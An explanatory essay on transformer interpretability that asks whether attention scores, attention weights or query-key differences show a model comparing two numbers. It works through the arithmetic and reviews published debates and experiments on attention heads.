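# Attention Scores and Query-Key Differences as Evidence That a Transformer Compares Two Things

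## What an attention head computes, and where a comparison could take place

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), keeps a list of numbers for each token, and updates those lists layer by layer to predict the next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which internal steps lead to that prediction. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, liken it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

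Many tasks seem to need comparison. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model which quarter in a five-year report had the worst sales. The figures are at different positions in the text, and attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from one position to another, so it is an obvious place to look for the comparison. To tell whether the comparison happens there, we need to look at the arithmetic of a single attention head.

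### From the residual stream to the head's output

At every token position the transformer keeps one vector, x, which starts out as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It is 512 numbers wide in the original transformer of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, and 3,584 wide in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Hindupur and colleagues studied. Four numbers will do for a worked example. Suppose the text has two tokens, with residual streams

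x₁ = (4, 1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (2, 2, 0, 0).

Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. Roughly, the query sets what the head searches for on behalf of a position, the key sets which searches a position will match, and the value is what the head fetches from a position once it has matched. In the example, let all three matrices be the identity, so that query, key and value each equal x. (Real heads compress. In the original transformer they take 512 numbers down to 64.)

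The attention score of position 2 for position j is a scaled dot product:

s₂ⱼ = q₂ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key, here 4. The dot product with the first key is 2×4 + 2×1 = 10, and with the second 2×2 + 2×2 = 8. Halving both gives scores of 5 and 4. There are no further scores to compute, because a model that writes from left to right lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The division by √d is there for the sake of training. As Vaswani and colleagues explain, if the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and very large scores push the next step into a region where the learning signal almost disappears.

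That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

With exp(5) ≈ 148.4 and exp(4) ≈ 54.6, the weights come to about 0.73 and 0.27. The weights of one query always sum to 1. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream. Here the average is 0.73 × (4, 1, 0, 0) + 0.27 × (2, 2, 0, 0) ≈ (3.46, 1.27, 0, 0). If W_O swaps the first pair of entries with the last pair, the head's output is (0, 0, 3.46, 1.27), and the residual stream at position 2 becomes

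x₂ = (2, 2, 3.46, 1.27).

Position 2 still has its own numbers in the first two entries, and now has a blend dominated by position 1 in the last two. The next step is the MLP, a feed-forward layer that processes each position separately. In the original design it computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, and newer models replace the max with other nonlinear functions. The MLP at position 2 receives information about position 1 only through what attention heads have added to x₂.

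Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's four matrices fall into two pairs. W_Q and W_K matter only through their product, which sets the scores; this is the QK circuit. W_V and W_O matter only through their product, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere; this is the OV circuit. One can separate the two by running a model, recording all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. Every head in the second run is linear and only moves vectors between positions and adds them up. So if a head does anything to two inputs beyond adding them, it does so in the QK circuit.

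Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that an attention score is bilinear, meaning linear in the query-side residual stream and linear in the key-side one. If each of those is a sum of interpretable features, the score is a sum of terms that each pair one query-side feature with one key-side feature. (Rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, complicate this slightly because they make the linear maps depend on position.) The individual query and key vectors are much more arbitrary than the scores. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives a short proof that multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix, and W_K by the inverse transpose of that matrix, changes the queries and keys but leaves every score the same.

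### Scores, weights, and what the softmax throws away

The literature uses "attention score" for two quantities. Kamath and colleagues refer to attention scores "prior to softmax", and Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, give scores and weights separate formulas. But *Transformer with Bidirectional Decoder for Speech Recognition* (2020) uses "attention scores" for the softmax's output, and *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) uses "attention scores or weights" as if the terms were interchangeable. Below, "score" means the number before the softmax and "weight" means the number after it.

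The distinction between scores and weights matters because they carry different information. Adding a constant c to every score of one query multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(c). This factor cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the weights stay the same. For example, scores of (5, 4), (1, 0) and (1005, 1004) all give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Menary and colleagues state the general result that the differences between a query's scores fully determine its weights. With only two positions, the first weight is 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))), which depends only on the difference between the two scores.

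Every attention head therefore "subtracts" in the trivial sense that its weights depend on differences between scores. This is not evidence that a model subtracts one number in its prompt from another.

The scores can be recovered from the weights, up to the lost constant. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, subtracts from each score the average score of the same query, and shows that taking logarithms of the weights and subtracting their average gives the same numbers. In the example, scores of 5 and 4 centre to +0.5 and −0.5. The logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27 are about −0.31 and −1.31, which also centre to +0.5 and −0.5. The lost constant is the baseline, the part of the score that one query gives to all keys alike. Lee points out that a long query vector produces large dot products with every key, relevant or not, so a high raw score by itself means little.

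The same cancellation works on the key side. Subtracting one fixed vector from every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the head's output does not change. *WildCat* (2026), a method for speeding up attention, relies on this.

In models that bend the scores before the softmax, however, the baseline does affect the weights. Some models pass their scores through a soft cap, c·tanh(s/c), to keep them from growing too large. With c = 5, scores of (5, 4) become about (3.81, 3.32) and give a first weight of 0.62, while (1, 0) becomes (0.99, 0) and still gives 0.73. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) discusses this exception for the softmax that picks the next token at the end of a model, but the algebra would be the same inside an attention head.

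### Equality, order and signed difference

A comparison, in the broad sense, is any computation whose result depends on how two inputs relate. For two numbers a and b, a model might compute whether they are equal, which is larger, or the signed difference a − b. The first two can be worked out from the signed difference, but not the other way around. Subtraction in the strict sense requires a result that tracks a − b regardless of the individual values of a and b, so that (7, 5) and (57, 55) give the same result.

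Evidence for one kind of comparison is easily mistaken for evidence of another. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes classifiers trained on the internal states of language models that had just read two numbers in different notations. In the higher layers, the classifiers identified the order of the two numbers, picking the larger with more than 95% accuracy. As a check, the researchers also estimated each number separately from the internal states and compared the two estimates. This method got worse once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and fell to chance when they were within about 15% of each other. For four of the seven open models, the classifiers did much better than this on close pairs, so the paper infers that those models "presumably" carry out the comparison themselves. It also concludes that the states encode how much bigger the larger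 number is. But a classifier can only establish that the information is present at some layer, not which component put it there or whether the model uses it.

Dot products are well suited to equality. If each value has its own direction, and queries and keys use the same directions, the score is highest where the two match. It is less obvious that a dot product can also subtract, but it can. Take a query (a, 1) and a key (1, −b):

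(a, 1) · (1, −b) = a − b

Ignoring the constant factor √d, the score is 2 when a = 7 and b = 5, and also when a = 57 and b = 55. This only requires the residual stream to have a constant entry and a direction along which its component is proportional to the number. So an attention score can, mathematically, compute a subtraction.

Getting the result out of the score is harder. The difference a − b is the sum of a term that depends only on the query and a term that depends only on the key. Menary and colleagues prove, to justify ignoring bias terms, that a term depending only on the query shifts all of that query's scores equally, so it cancels in the softmax. Suppose a query with a = 7 can attend to two positions, with b = 5 and b = 3. The scores are 2 and 4, and the weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. If a = 100 instead, the scores are 95 and 97, but the weights are the same. The head computes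 both subtractions correctly, but its weights depend only on the difference between the two values of b, not on a.

The attention weight can still reflect the subtraction if the head can also attend to a position with a fixed score. If we add a position with key (0, 0), its score is 0 for every query. With a single number b = 5, the weight on that number is then about 0.88 when a = 7, exactly 0.5 when a = 5, and about 0.12 when a = 3. This weight depends only on a − b. An attention sink, a position that receives attention when a head has nothing to retrieve, might serve as this fixed alternative, but that has to be checked for each head.

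Most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention layer. If the original length depends on the number, the score becomes (a − b) divided by a quantity that varies. The score keeps its sign but its size is distorted, so a head built to subtract might show which number is larger more reliably than it shows the difference between them. The distortion depends on how much the lengths vary. In transformers that Menary and colleagues trained on addition problems, 90% of the vectors that mattered to a head were within about 20% of the typical length.

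### Three places for a comparison, and what each predicts for the weights

The score is one place where a comparison could occur. If a comparison happens there and affects the rest of the model, the attention weights must change when the relation between a and b changes. A head that tests for equality would attend most strongly when the two match. A head that subtracts would give the same weight for (7, 5) as for (57, 55), and a different one for (5, 7). An experimenter has to vary both numbers to see this, because the head with no fixed alternative, described above, also produced a weight that changed, but in response to b alone.

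A comparison could also take place when the head's output is added to the residual stream. Suppose some direction of the residual stream at the second number already holds a = 7. A head reads b = 5 from the other position, and its OV circuit writes the number with its sign reversed along the same direction, so the sum is 7 + (−5) = 2. Here the QK circuit only has to find the position of b, and the attention weight on that position must stay nearly the same whatever the numbers are. If the weight fell from 1 to 0.73, the result would be 7 − 3.65 = 3.35 instead of 2.

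The comparison could also take place in the MLP. If the head copies b into its own direction, the residual stream holds 7 and 5 in separate directions, and a neuron that reads the first with weight +1 and the second with weight −1 computes max(0, 7 − 5) = 2. A partner neuron with the signs reversed gives 0. As before, the head attends to b regardless of its value. The MLP's role here has had less scrutiny than it deserves, partly because Elhage and colleagues built their framework on small models without MLPs. They called their limited success in understanding MLP layers a major weakness of the work.

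Attention weights can help distinguish a comparison in the score from one further downstream, but they can't show whether a downstream comparison happens in the addition or the MLP, because in both cases the head would attend to the same place every time. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hindupur and colleagues found a head that attends to the first of two numbers regardless of its value, and traced the comparison to MLP neurons. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) summarises a similar result for GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", certain heads attend to the 32, whatever year is in that position, and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. Anyone who searched these models for a head whose attention depends on the size of the numbers would have wrongly concluded that no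 comparison was taking place.

### Activation patching and ablation

Looking at weights or scores does not show whether the model's answer depends on what one sees there. Testing this requires intervening on the model, and the two standard ways to do so are activation patching and ablation.

Activation patching takes an internal activation from one run of the model and puts it in place of the corresponding activation in another run. Hindupur and colleagues asked Qwen for the maximum of two numbers, once with (60, 10) and once with (3, 10), and moved activations from the former run into the latter. Where the patch had an effect, the model answered 3. It did not answer 60, so what the patch had carried over was the information that the *first* number is the larger, without the number itself. To score the effect they use the gap between the model's preferences for the two candidate answers,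 and compute

(gap after patching − gap in the unpatched run) / (gap in the source run − gap in the unpatched run)

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and around 1 if it carries the whole effect, though they treat the denominator as no more than a rough scale. An experimenter can patch a whole head, a single direction within its output, or the output of an MLP. One can also patch an early component while holding a later one at its old value, which tests whether the effect passes through the later one.

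Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average over many inputs, and measures what the model can no longer do. It finds the parts a behaviour depends on, which include more than the parts that perform it. Deleting a head that only copies b to the position of a makes the comparison fail, as deleting the neurons that compare would. A null result can also mislead, because other heads may compensate for the one removed. Kamath and colleagues found that they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of a model's heads to change its behaviour, and suspect that when one head stops attending, heads in later layers start to attend in its place. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to produce the same effect.

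Researchers disagree about which of these quantities shows that a model is comparing two items. Some use the attention weights, and treat a shift of weight towards one item as a sign that the model has compared it with the other. Others consider the weights too coarse, because the softmax discards part of what the head computed, and instead measure differences among the queries, keys and scores. Still others hold that attention usually only brings together information about the two items and that the comparison happens afterwards, in which case neither the weights nor the queries and keys would show it.

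## The case for reading attention weights, and how they mislead

One argument for reading attention weights is that they are the exact proportions in which a head mixes its value vectors. Gradients, a common alternative measure of importance, only estimate how the output would respond to a small change.

Low weights are informative too. If a head gives a position a weight of 0.001, it takes almost nothing from that position unless the value vector there is very large. If every head at one number's position gives almost no weight to another number's position, any information about the second number that reaches the first position must have come through a third.

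Attention weights are also easy to collect, since one ordinary run of the model produces all of them. They have led researchers to heads that turned out to affect the model's output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) describes two well-known types. When a word has occurred earlier in the text, an induction head attends to whatever followed it last time and makes the model more likely to repeat that. A retrieval head fetches a fact from a long text. Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in 2025 by hiding a sentence (the "needle") in a long document and picking the heads whose strongest attention fell on the needle token that the model was about to output. When Gema and colleagues disabled the top 50 of these heads in Qwen3-8B, its score on a retrieval test fell from 0.401 to 0.292. Disabling randomly chosen heads left the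 score between 0.358 and 0.402.

### The dispute of 2019

Researchers first argued about attention weights in recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads a text word by word. These networks had one attention layer on top, which weighted the words before the final decision. Researchers often presented a heatmap of those weights as the reason for the decision.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran three tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in the output when the word is deleted. For film reviews, the rank correlation with the gradient averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Next they shuffled the weights among the words and found many texts where this hardly affected the output, even though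 the original weights were concentrated on a few words. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the real ones that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative review, the real weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. They argued that neither set of weights could then be the explanation. One exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words settle the diagnosis and changing the weights did change the prediction.

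Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network alone, so no trained model had ever produced them. Besides, the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false. They ran four tests of their own:

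- They forced all weights to be equal. On one news dataset accuracy (F1, where 1 is perfect) only fell from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset cannot settle whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points, to see how much the weights vary by chance. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot.
- They gave the trained weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes this network scored 0.753 with the borrowed weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights.
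- They trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked, but the resulting weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's, and on three of the four datasets they were poor guides for the simpler network.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained weights capture something meaningful, but that researchers should be wary of treating them as the only true explanation of a prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights of trained classifiers and similarly concluded in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

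The dispute was about which words drive a label, in models that few people use now, and it doesn't settle whether a transformer compares two numbers. But one of Jain and Wallace's concerns also applies to transformers. They suspected the correlations were weak because the recurrent network had mixed the words together before attention was applied. In a simpler model without that mixing, the correlation for film reviews was about 0.65. A transformer also mixes its tokens, from the first layer on, so a head in layer 20 that attends to the position of the number 5 may be retrieving information that an earlier head put there.

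### A large weight on a short vector

What a head adds to the residual stream is the weight times a vector, and that vector can be short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the contribution of position j to position i as

aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

and proposed measuring the length of this whole product instead of a alone. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position where f(x) has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a position where it has length 2. The contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.2, so the position with the small weight contributes more.

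Their main test was on BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights made no difference to its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that, for separators, the weight and the length of f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69. The large weights mostly fell on short vectors, so the separators contributed little.

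For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and in a typical head the length of f(x) varied by about 22% around its average. So this failure is severe for separators and punctuation but mild for most words, where a word with a weight of 0.6 will usually still contribute more than one with a weight of 0.2. But rarer words tended to have longer vectors, so a rare word tends to contribute more than a common word with the same weight.

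### The same weights, different outputs

A vector's length does not show its direction, and two heads with the same weights but different OV circuits can write entirely different things. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions Yuki and the Eiffel Tower, and a question whose answer is "Yuki". Head A gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30, but what it writes has no effect on the model's preference for "Yuki", while head B gives it a weight of only 0.08 but strongly increases that preference. Someone reading only the weights would conclude that head A matters more to the answer.

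Their method, logit-contribution scoring, measures the push directly. For each source position j it computes

φⱼ = u · (aⱼ W_O vⱼ)

where u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the model's preference for the correct answer. In the illustration φ is about 0 for head A and 1.3 for head B. A head's overall score is the sum of φ over the needle minus the sum over the rest of the text, adjusted for length.

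Disabling the 50 heads ranked highest by Gema and colleagues' method lowered Qwen3-8B's retrieval score to 0.000, compared with 0.292 for Wu and colleagues' heads. The two methods differ in more than the OV circuit, so Gema and colleagues also ran a control that replaced φ with the plain attention weight a and kept everything else. Disabling the control's top 50 heads lowered the score to 0.148. By that measure, about half of the improvement on Qwen3-8B was unrelated to what the heads write. Across six models, the full method did clearly better than the control on three and about equally well on two. On the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, the control did better. Disabling its top 20 heads left a score of 0.118, against 0.369 for the full method. I think these results suggest that ignoring the OV circuit makes the search for important heads less reliable but still useful.

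Logit-contribution scoring can also miss relevant heads, because it counts only what a head writes directly towards the answer. A head that fetches b so that an MLP can subtract it from a may write nothing in the direction of any answer, and would then score near zero. Gema and colleagues also found that disabling the heads they scored highest left simple addition and subtraction intact, so the heads that find facts in a long text are probably not the ones a model needs for these calculations.

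### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with no useful information to retrieve often puts most of its weight on an attention sink, typically the first token. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key vector is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the scores are still high.

The value vector at the sink is short as well. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, found that its median length was between 0.05 and 0.30 of a typical value vector in the same head, across five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that a head's output can be no longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of its values. If the sink has a weight of 0.95 and a value of length 0.1,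 and the remaining 0.05 goes to values of length 1, the output has a length of at most 0.145, so the head is nearly switched off. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this is useful because it keeps a model from mixing its tokens too much.

Some sinks do affect the model's computation. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that switch a head off from sinks that broadcast, which add the same substantial vector to many positions. The two kinds look identical in a heatmap. In image transformers, setting the value vector at each sink to zero changed little for the first kind but substantially altered the model's final representations for broadcasting sinks. Substituting the value vector from a different image had a much smaller effect, so the broadcast was largely the same for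 every image. They did not run these tests on language models.

Researchers who want to see how a head divides its attention between two numbers may be tempted to drop the sink and rescale the remaining weights. This can delete the comparison. Take the subtracting head from earlier, whose score for a number b is a − b, and let it attend to b = 5, b = 3 and a sink with a fixed score of 0:

| | Weight on 5 | Weight on 3 | Weight on sink | 5 and 3 after dropping the sink |
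|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 7 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| a = 3 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.12 and 0.88 |

Without the sink, nothing in the weights depends on a.

### Weights near 1

When one score is far above the rest, its weight is close to 1 and barely changes if that score rises further. With two positions, a gap of 5 between the scores gives a weight of 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995, which look the same on a heatmap. A head that subtracts two numbers could look like one that only tests which is larger, because differences of 10 and 50 both give a weight of almost 1.

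Lee's logarithms, described above, can in principle recover the gap if the software kept the tiny weights. A gap of 20 leaves a weight of about 0.000000002 on the other position, and a common 16-bit number format rounds that weight to zero.

Later layers receive only the head's output, so if the weight is practically 1 for differences of both 10 and 50, they can't use this head to tell the two apart. The scores would then reveal a subtraction whose exact result doesn't reach them. But a change in the score that barely affects the weights in a short test prompt may decide where the head attends in a long one, where there are more positions. If 1,000 other positions all have the same lower score, a gap of 5 gives the top position a weight of only 0.13, while a gap of 10 still gives it 0.96.

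### Averaging over heads

Heatmaps often show attention weights averaged over all heads in a layer, and the average can show a pattern that no single head has. If one head attends only to the larger of two numbers and another only to the smaller, their average is split evenly between the two numbers. Averaging also makes a change in one head look smaller. If one head in sixteen changes its weight on a number from 0.12 to 0.88 depending on the comparison, and the other heads stay the same, the average changes by less than 0.05.

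Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions without generating text. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description, with a marker token in front, and the model computes the option's score from its marker. In the six layers where the markers attended most to their own option's name, they gave it 12.3% of their attention when averaged over heads. But one head in layer 16 gave the name 74.8%, and 21 heads gave it more than 30%.

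### A test over 448 heads

Khan and colleagues then tested whether such heads affect the model's choices. They moved the option names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model followed the name. Their main fine-tuned version of Laya did so on 58.8% of 951 questions. For each of its 448 heads, they measured the attention from the markers to their own names, then replaced the head's output with its average and measured how far the model's preference for the misplaced name fell. The rank correlation between the attention and the fall in preference was 0.01, with an uncertainty interval from −0.08 to 0.11.

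This result is easy to overstate. Replacing a head's output removes everything the head does, including fetching information from places other than the name. The heads also compensate for one another, so a head could be reading the name and still show almost no effect when it alone is removed. Removing any single head reduced name-following by at most 8.8 percentage points. A closer test would block only the attention from markers to names, one head at a time, but Khan and colleagues blocked it in all heads of a layer together. The questions were also synthetic and short, averaging about 100 tokens, and all the models shared one architecture, which reads the whole text at once instead of writing from left to right.

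For whole layers, attention was a better guide. Across 13 groups of four consecutive layers, attention to the name correlated at 0.73 with the effect of blocking it, though the groups overlap, so they are not 13 independent measurements. High attention still did not always mean a large effect. Layers 5 and 6 were among the six with the most attention to the name, but blocking that attention anywhere in layers 0 to 7 changed name-following by at most 0.6 points. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 cut name-following from 66.9% to 16.2% on a sample of 320 questions.

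The most telling result, to my mind, comes from a version of Laya that Khan and colleagues trained with shuffled names.

The retrained model followed the name on only 10.9% of the questions, yet its attention to the names was distributed over the layers almost exactly as before retraining, with a correlation of 0.96. Blocking its attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised name-following from 11.2% to 55.9% on the smaller sample. The model was still reading the names, but the descriptions now outweighed them, which is almost impossible to tell from the attention profiles of the two versions.

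### What a weight between two numbers supports

Suppose a head at the token "7" gives a weight of 0.9 to the token "5". Information can then move from the position of "5" to the position of "7". But the weight could be 0.9 whether the model compares the two numbers in the attention score, in the addition to the residual stream, or in the MLP. It could also be 0.9 if the head is fetching something unrelated to either number.

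A model can also choose between items without attention between them. Khan and colleagues blocked the markers' attention to the tokens of the other options, where one might expect Laya to compare them. Blocking it in any group of four layers changed name-following by at most 5.9 points, roughly the margin of error. Laya may largely score each option separately and compare them only in the final softmax over their scores.

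Defenders of attention weights can accept all this and reply that they use the weights to generate hypotheses, which they then test by intervening. They need hypotheses because nobody can run every intervention on all of the thousands of heads in a large model. The record supports this approach. Attention weights led researchers to the retrieval heads, indicated roughly the right layers in Laya, and identified important heads in Gemma-3-27B better than a method that also takes the OV circuit into account.

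How well this works for comparison depends on which heads one looks for. Searching for heads that connect the positions of two numbers should find most candidates, including heads that only copy. Searching for heads whose weights change with the numbers is riskier, because it would miss copying heads like the one in Qwen2.5.

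## What "query-key difference" can mean, and what each version measures

No paper appears to define a standard measure called "query-key difference". The phrase could refer to at least four quantities, which measure different things and can support different conclusions about the same head.

| Version | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vector distance | ‖q − k‖ | How far apart are this query and this key? |
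| Score contrast | q · (k₁ − k₂) | Why does this position attend to one key more than to another? |
| Score change | q′ · k′ − q · k | Why did the score change between two runs? |
| Contrastive covariance | average of q kᵀ over matching pairs, minus the average over non-matching pairs | Along which directions do queries and keys encode a feature that the head matches? |

These formulas and most of the examples below leave out the division by √d, which only rescales all of a head's scores by the same factor.

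### Vector distance

The most literal version subtracts the key from the query and takes the length of the result. Multiplying out the square shows how this relates to the score:

‖q − k‖² = (q − k) · (q − k) = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q·k

For a single query, ‖q‖² is the same whichever key one looks at. If all the keys have the same length too, only the last term varies, and the nearest key is the one with the highest score. If the keys differ in length, a long key can score highly and still be far away. Suppose k₂ is longer than k₁ and has the higher score. It is also the nearer key only if its lead is big enough:

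q·k₂ − q·k₁ > (‖k₂‖² − ‖k₁‖²) / 2

If q = (1, 0), k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (3, 2), the dot-product scores are 1 for k₁ and 3 for k₂, so the head gives k₂ more weight. But k₁ is nearer to q, at a distance of 0 compared with 2.83 for k₂. The score for k₂ is only 2 higher, and it would have to be more than 6 higher, which is half the difference between the keys' squared lengths (13 and 1), for k₂ to be nearer.

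Doubling the query and halving both keys gives a query of (2, 0) and keys of (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1). The scores are still 1 and 3, but the distances are now 1.5 and 1.12, so k₂ has become the nearer key. Multiplying the query by any nonzero c and dividing the keys by c leaves the scores unchanged, and in this example k₂ becomes the nearer key once c passes √3, or about 1.73.

Nothing the model does depends on c. Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K leaves every score, weight and output unchanged, which is a special case of the invariance that *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* proves. Two researchers who measured distances before and after the change would disagree about which key the query is close to, even though they were studying the same function. Training may favour some values of c, for example because it penalises large weights, but this doesn't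 affect what the head compares.

Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between query and key, doesn't depend on c, but it still depends on other invertible changes. If q and k are both (1, 1), their score is 2 and their cosine is 1. Doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key gives (2, 1) and (0.5, 1), which leaves the score at 2 but lowers the cosine to 0.8.

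Rotary position encoding is one of two common design choices that reduce this freedom. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. A change to W_Q and W_K then has to preserve the scores at every relative position. If each pair rotates at its own speed, the only changes that meet this requirement are those that scale and rotate each pair as a unit. For queries with 128 entries, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128. Doubling all queries and halving all keys is still permitted, so the example above also works in a rotary model.

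Query-key normalisation is a stronger restriction, because it rescales every query and key to a standard length before the dot product. If this were the last step, all keys would have equal length and distance would rank them exactly as the score does. But models usually then multiply each entry by a learned gain, which lets the lengths vary again. Doubling the gains on the queries and halving those on the keys also leaves every score unchanged.

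Even with the scale settled, distance can suggest a subtraction that the head does not perform. Suppose a head's query is just the number a, and its key just the number b. The distance is 2 for both (7, 5) and (57, 55), as subtraction in the strict sense requires, but that subtraction comes from the researcher's distance formula. The head multiplies the numbers instead, giving scores of 35 and 3,135. Distance can also miss a subtraction that the head does perform. The subtracting head from earlier, with query (a, 1) and key (1, −b), gives both pairs a score of 2, but the distances are about 8.5 and 79.2.

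A head can be built so that nearness does determine its attention. Give it the query (a, 1) and the key (b, −b²/2), and the score is

ab − b²/2 = a²/2 − (a − b)²/2

The term a²/2 is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax, and the head attends most to the number closest to a. The head does compare the numbers, but it ignores the sign of the difference, so with a = 7 it treats 5 and 9 alike. A researcher can detect this comparison from the scores without measuring any distance between q and k.

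The closest published method to measuring vector distance is plotting queries and keys together in one space. Yeh and colleagues did this in 2023 to look for general patterns in attention, according to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026). Anyone looking at such a plot is likely to assume that a query attends most to the keys nearest it. In the language-model heads that Lee and colleagues plotted, the direction of greatest variation separated the queries from the keys, and only the next two directions showed queries lining up with the keys they matched. A raw distance in such a head would mostly measure the gap between the queries as a group and the keys as a group. Adding the same vector to every key could close that gap without changing any attention weight.

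Some researchers compare queries with queries or keys with keys instead. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) looks for signs that a head in an image transformer detects when two patches belong to the same object. It tests the similarity of the patches' queries, the similarity of their keys, the query-key scores and the attention weights. Belonging to the same object is a symmetric relation, so the paper averages the scores and weights over both directions, from patch i to patch j and from j to i. Averaging a subtraction this way would always give zero, because (a − b) + (b − a) = 0.

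### Score contrast

A score contrast keeps the query fixed and subtracts one key from another. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two scores (with the √d restored) and Z for the sum of the exponentials of all the query's scores. The softmax gives each position a weight of exp(s)/Z, so

log(weight 1) − log(weight 2) = (s₁ − log Z) − (s₂ − log Z) = s₁ − s₂

The contrast therefore has none of the arbitrariness of vector distance. Rescaling queries against keys leaves it alone, and so do the constant shifts that cancel in the softmax. (In a model that caps its scores before the softmax, the difference of log weights equals the contrast between the capped scores.)

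The two scores being compared have to come from the same query. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that keys compete for each query's attention, so a key's score matters only relative to the other keys' scores for that query, while queries do not compete for a key. If one query gives a key a score of 5 and another gives it 3, the second query may still attend to it more, because it may give the other keys lower scores.

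*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses a score contrast to find out why a head attends more to one name than another. It studies GPT-2 small on sentences that introduce John and Mary, name Mary again as the giver of some milk, and stop just before the recipient's name, "John". Three heads, mainly in layer 9, copy "John" into the prediction. Head 7 of layer 10 then attends back to "John" in the text and makes the model less likely to repeat it. The paper calls this copy suppression and suggests it may keep the model from being overconfident.

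For the query at the end of the sentence, they computed

Δs = qᵀ W (k_John − k_Mary)

where q and k are here the residual streams that the head reads, W is its combined query-key matrix, and k_Mary comes from the first "Mary". Each residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, and Δs is linear on both sides, so it splits into a grid of terms that each pair one component on the query side with one on the key side. The largest terms paired two of the name-copying heads on the query side with the first MLP on the key side. In GPT-2 small, that MLP does much of the work of encoding which token is at a position. So the head seems to check the names in the text against the name that the model is about to predict, which is a test for equality carried out in the attention score.

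McDougall and colleagues then tested this account by splitting the copying heads' contribution again, into the part along the direction that raises the probability of "John" and the part perpendicular to it. If the head responded only to the predicted token, the perpendicular part should hardly matter. For both heads, it mattered slightly more than the other part, and the researchers do not know what it represents. The contrast had located the components responsible for the preference, but the account of what those components send was at most half right.

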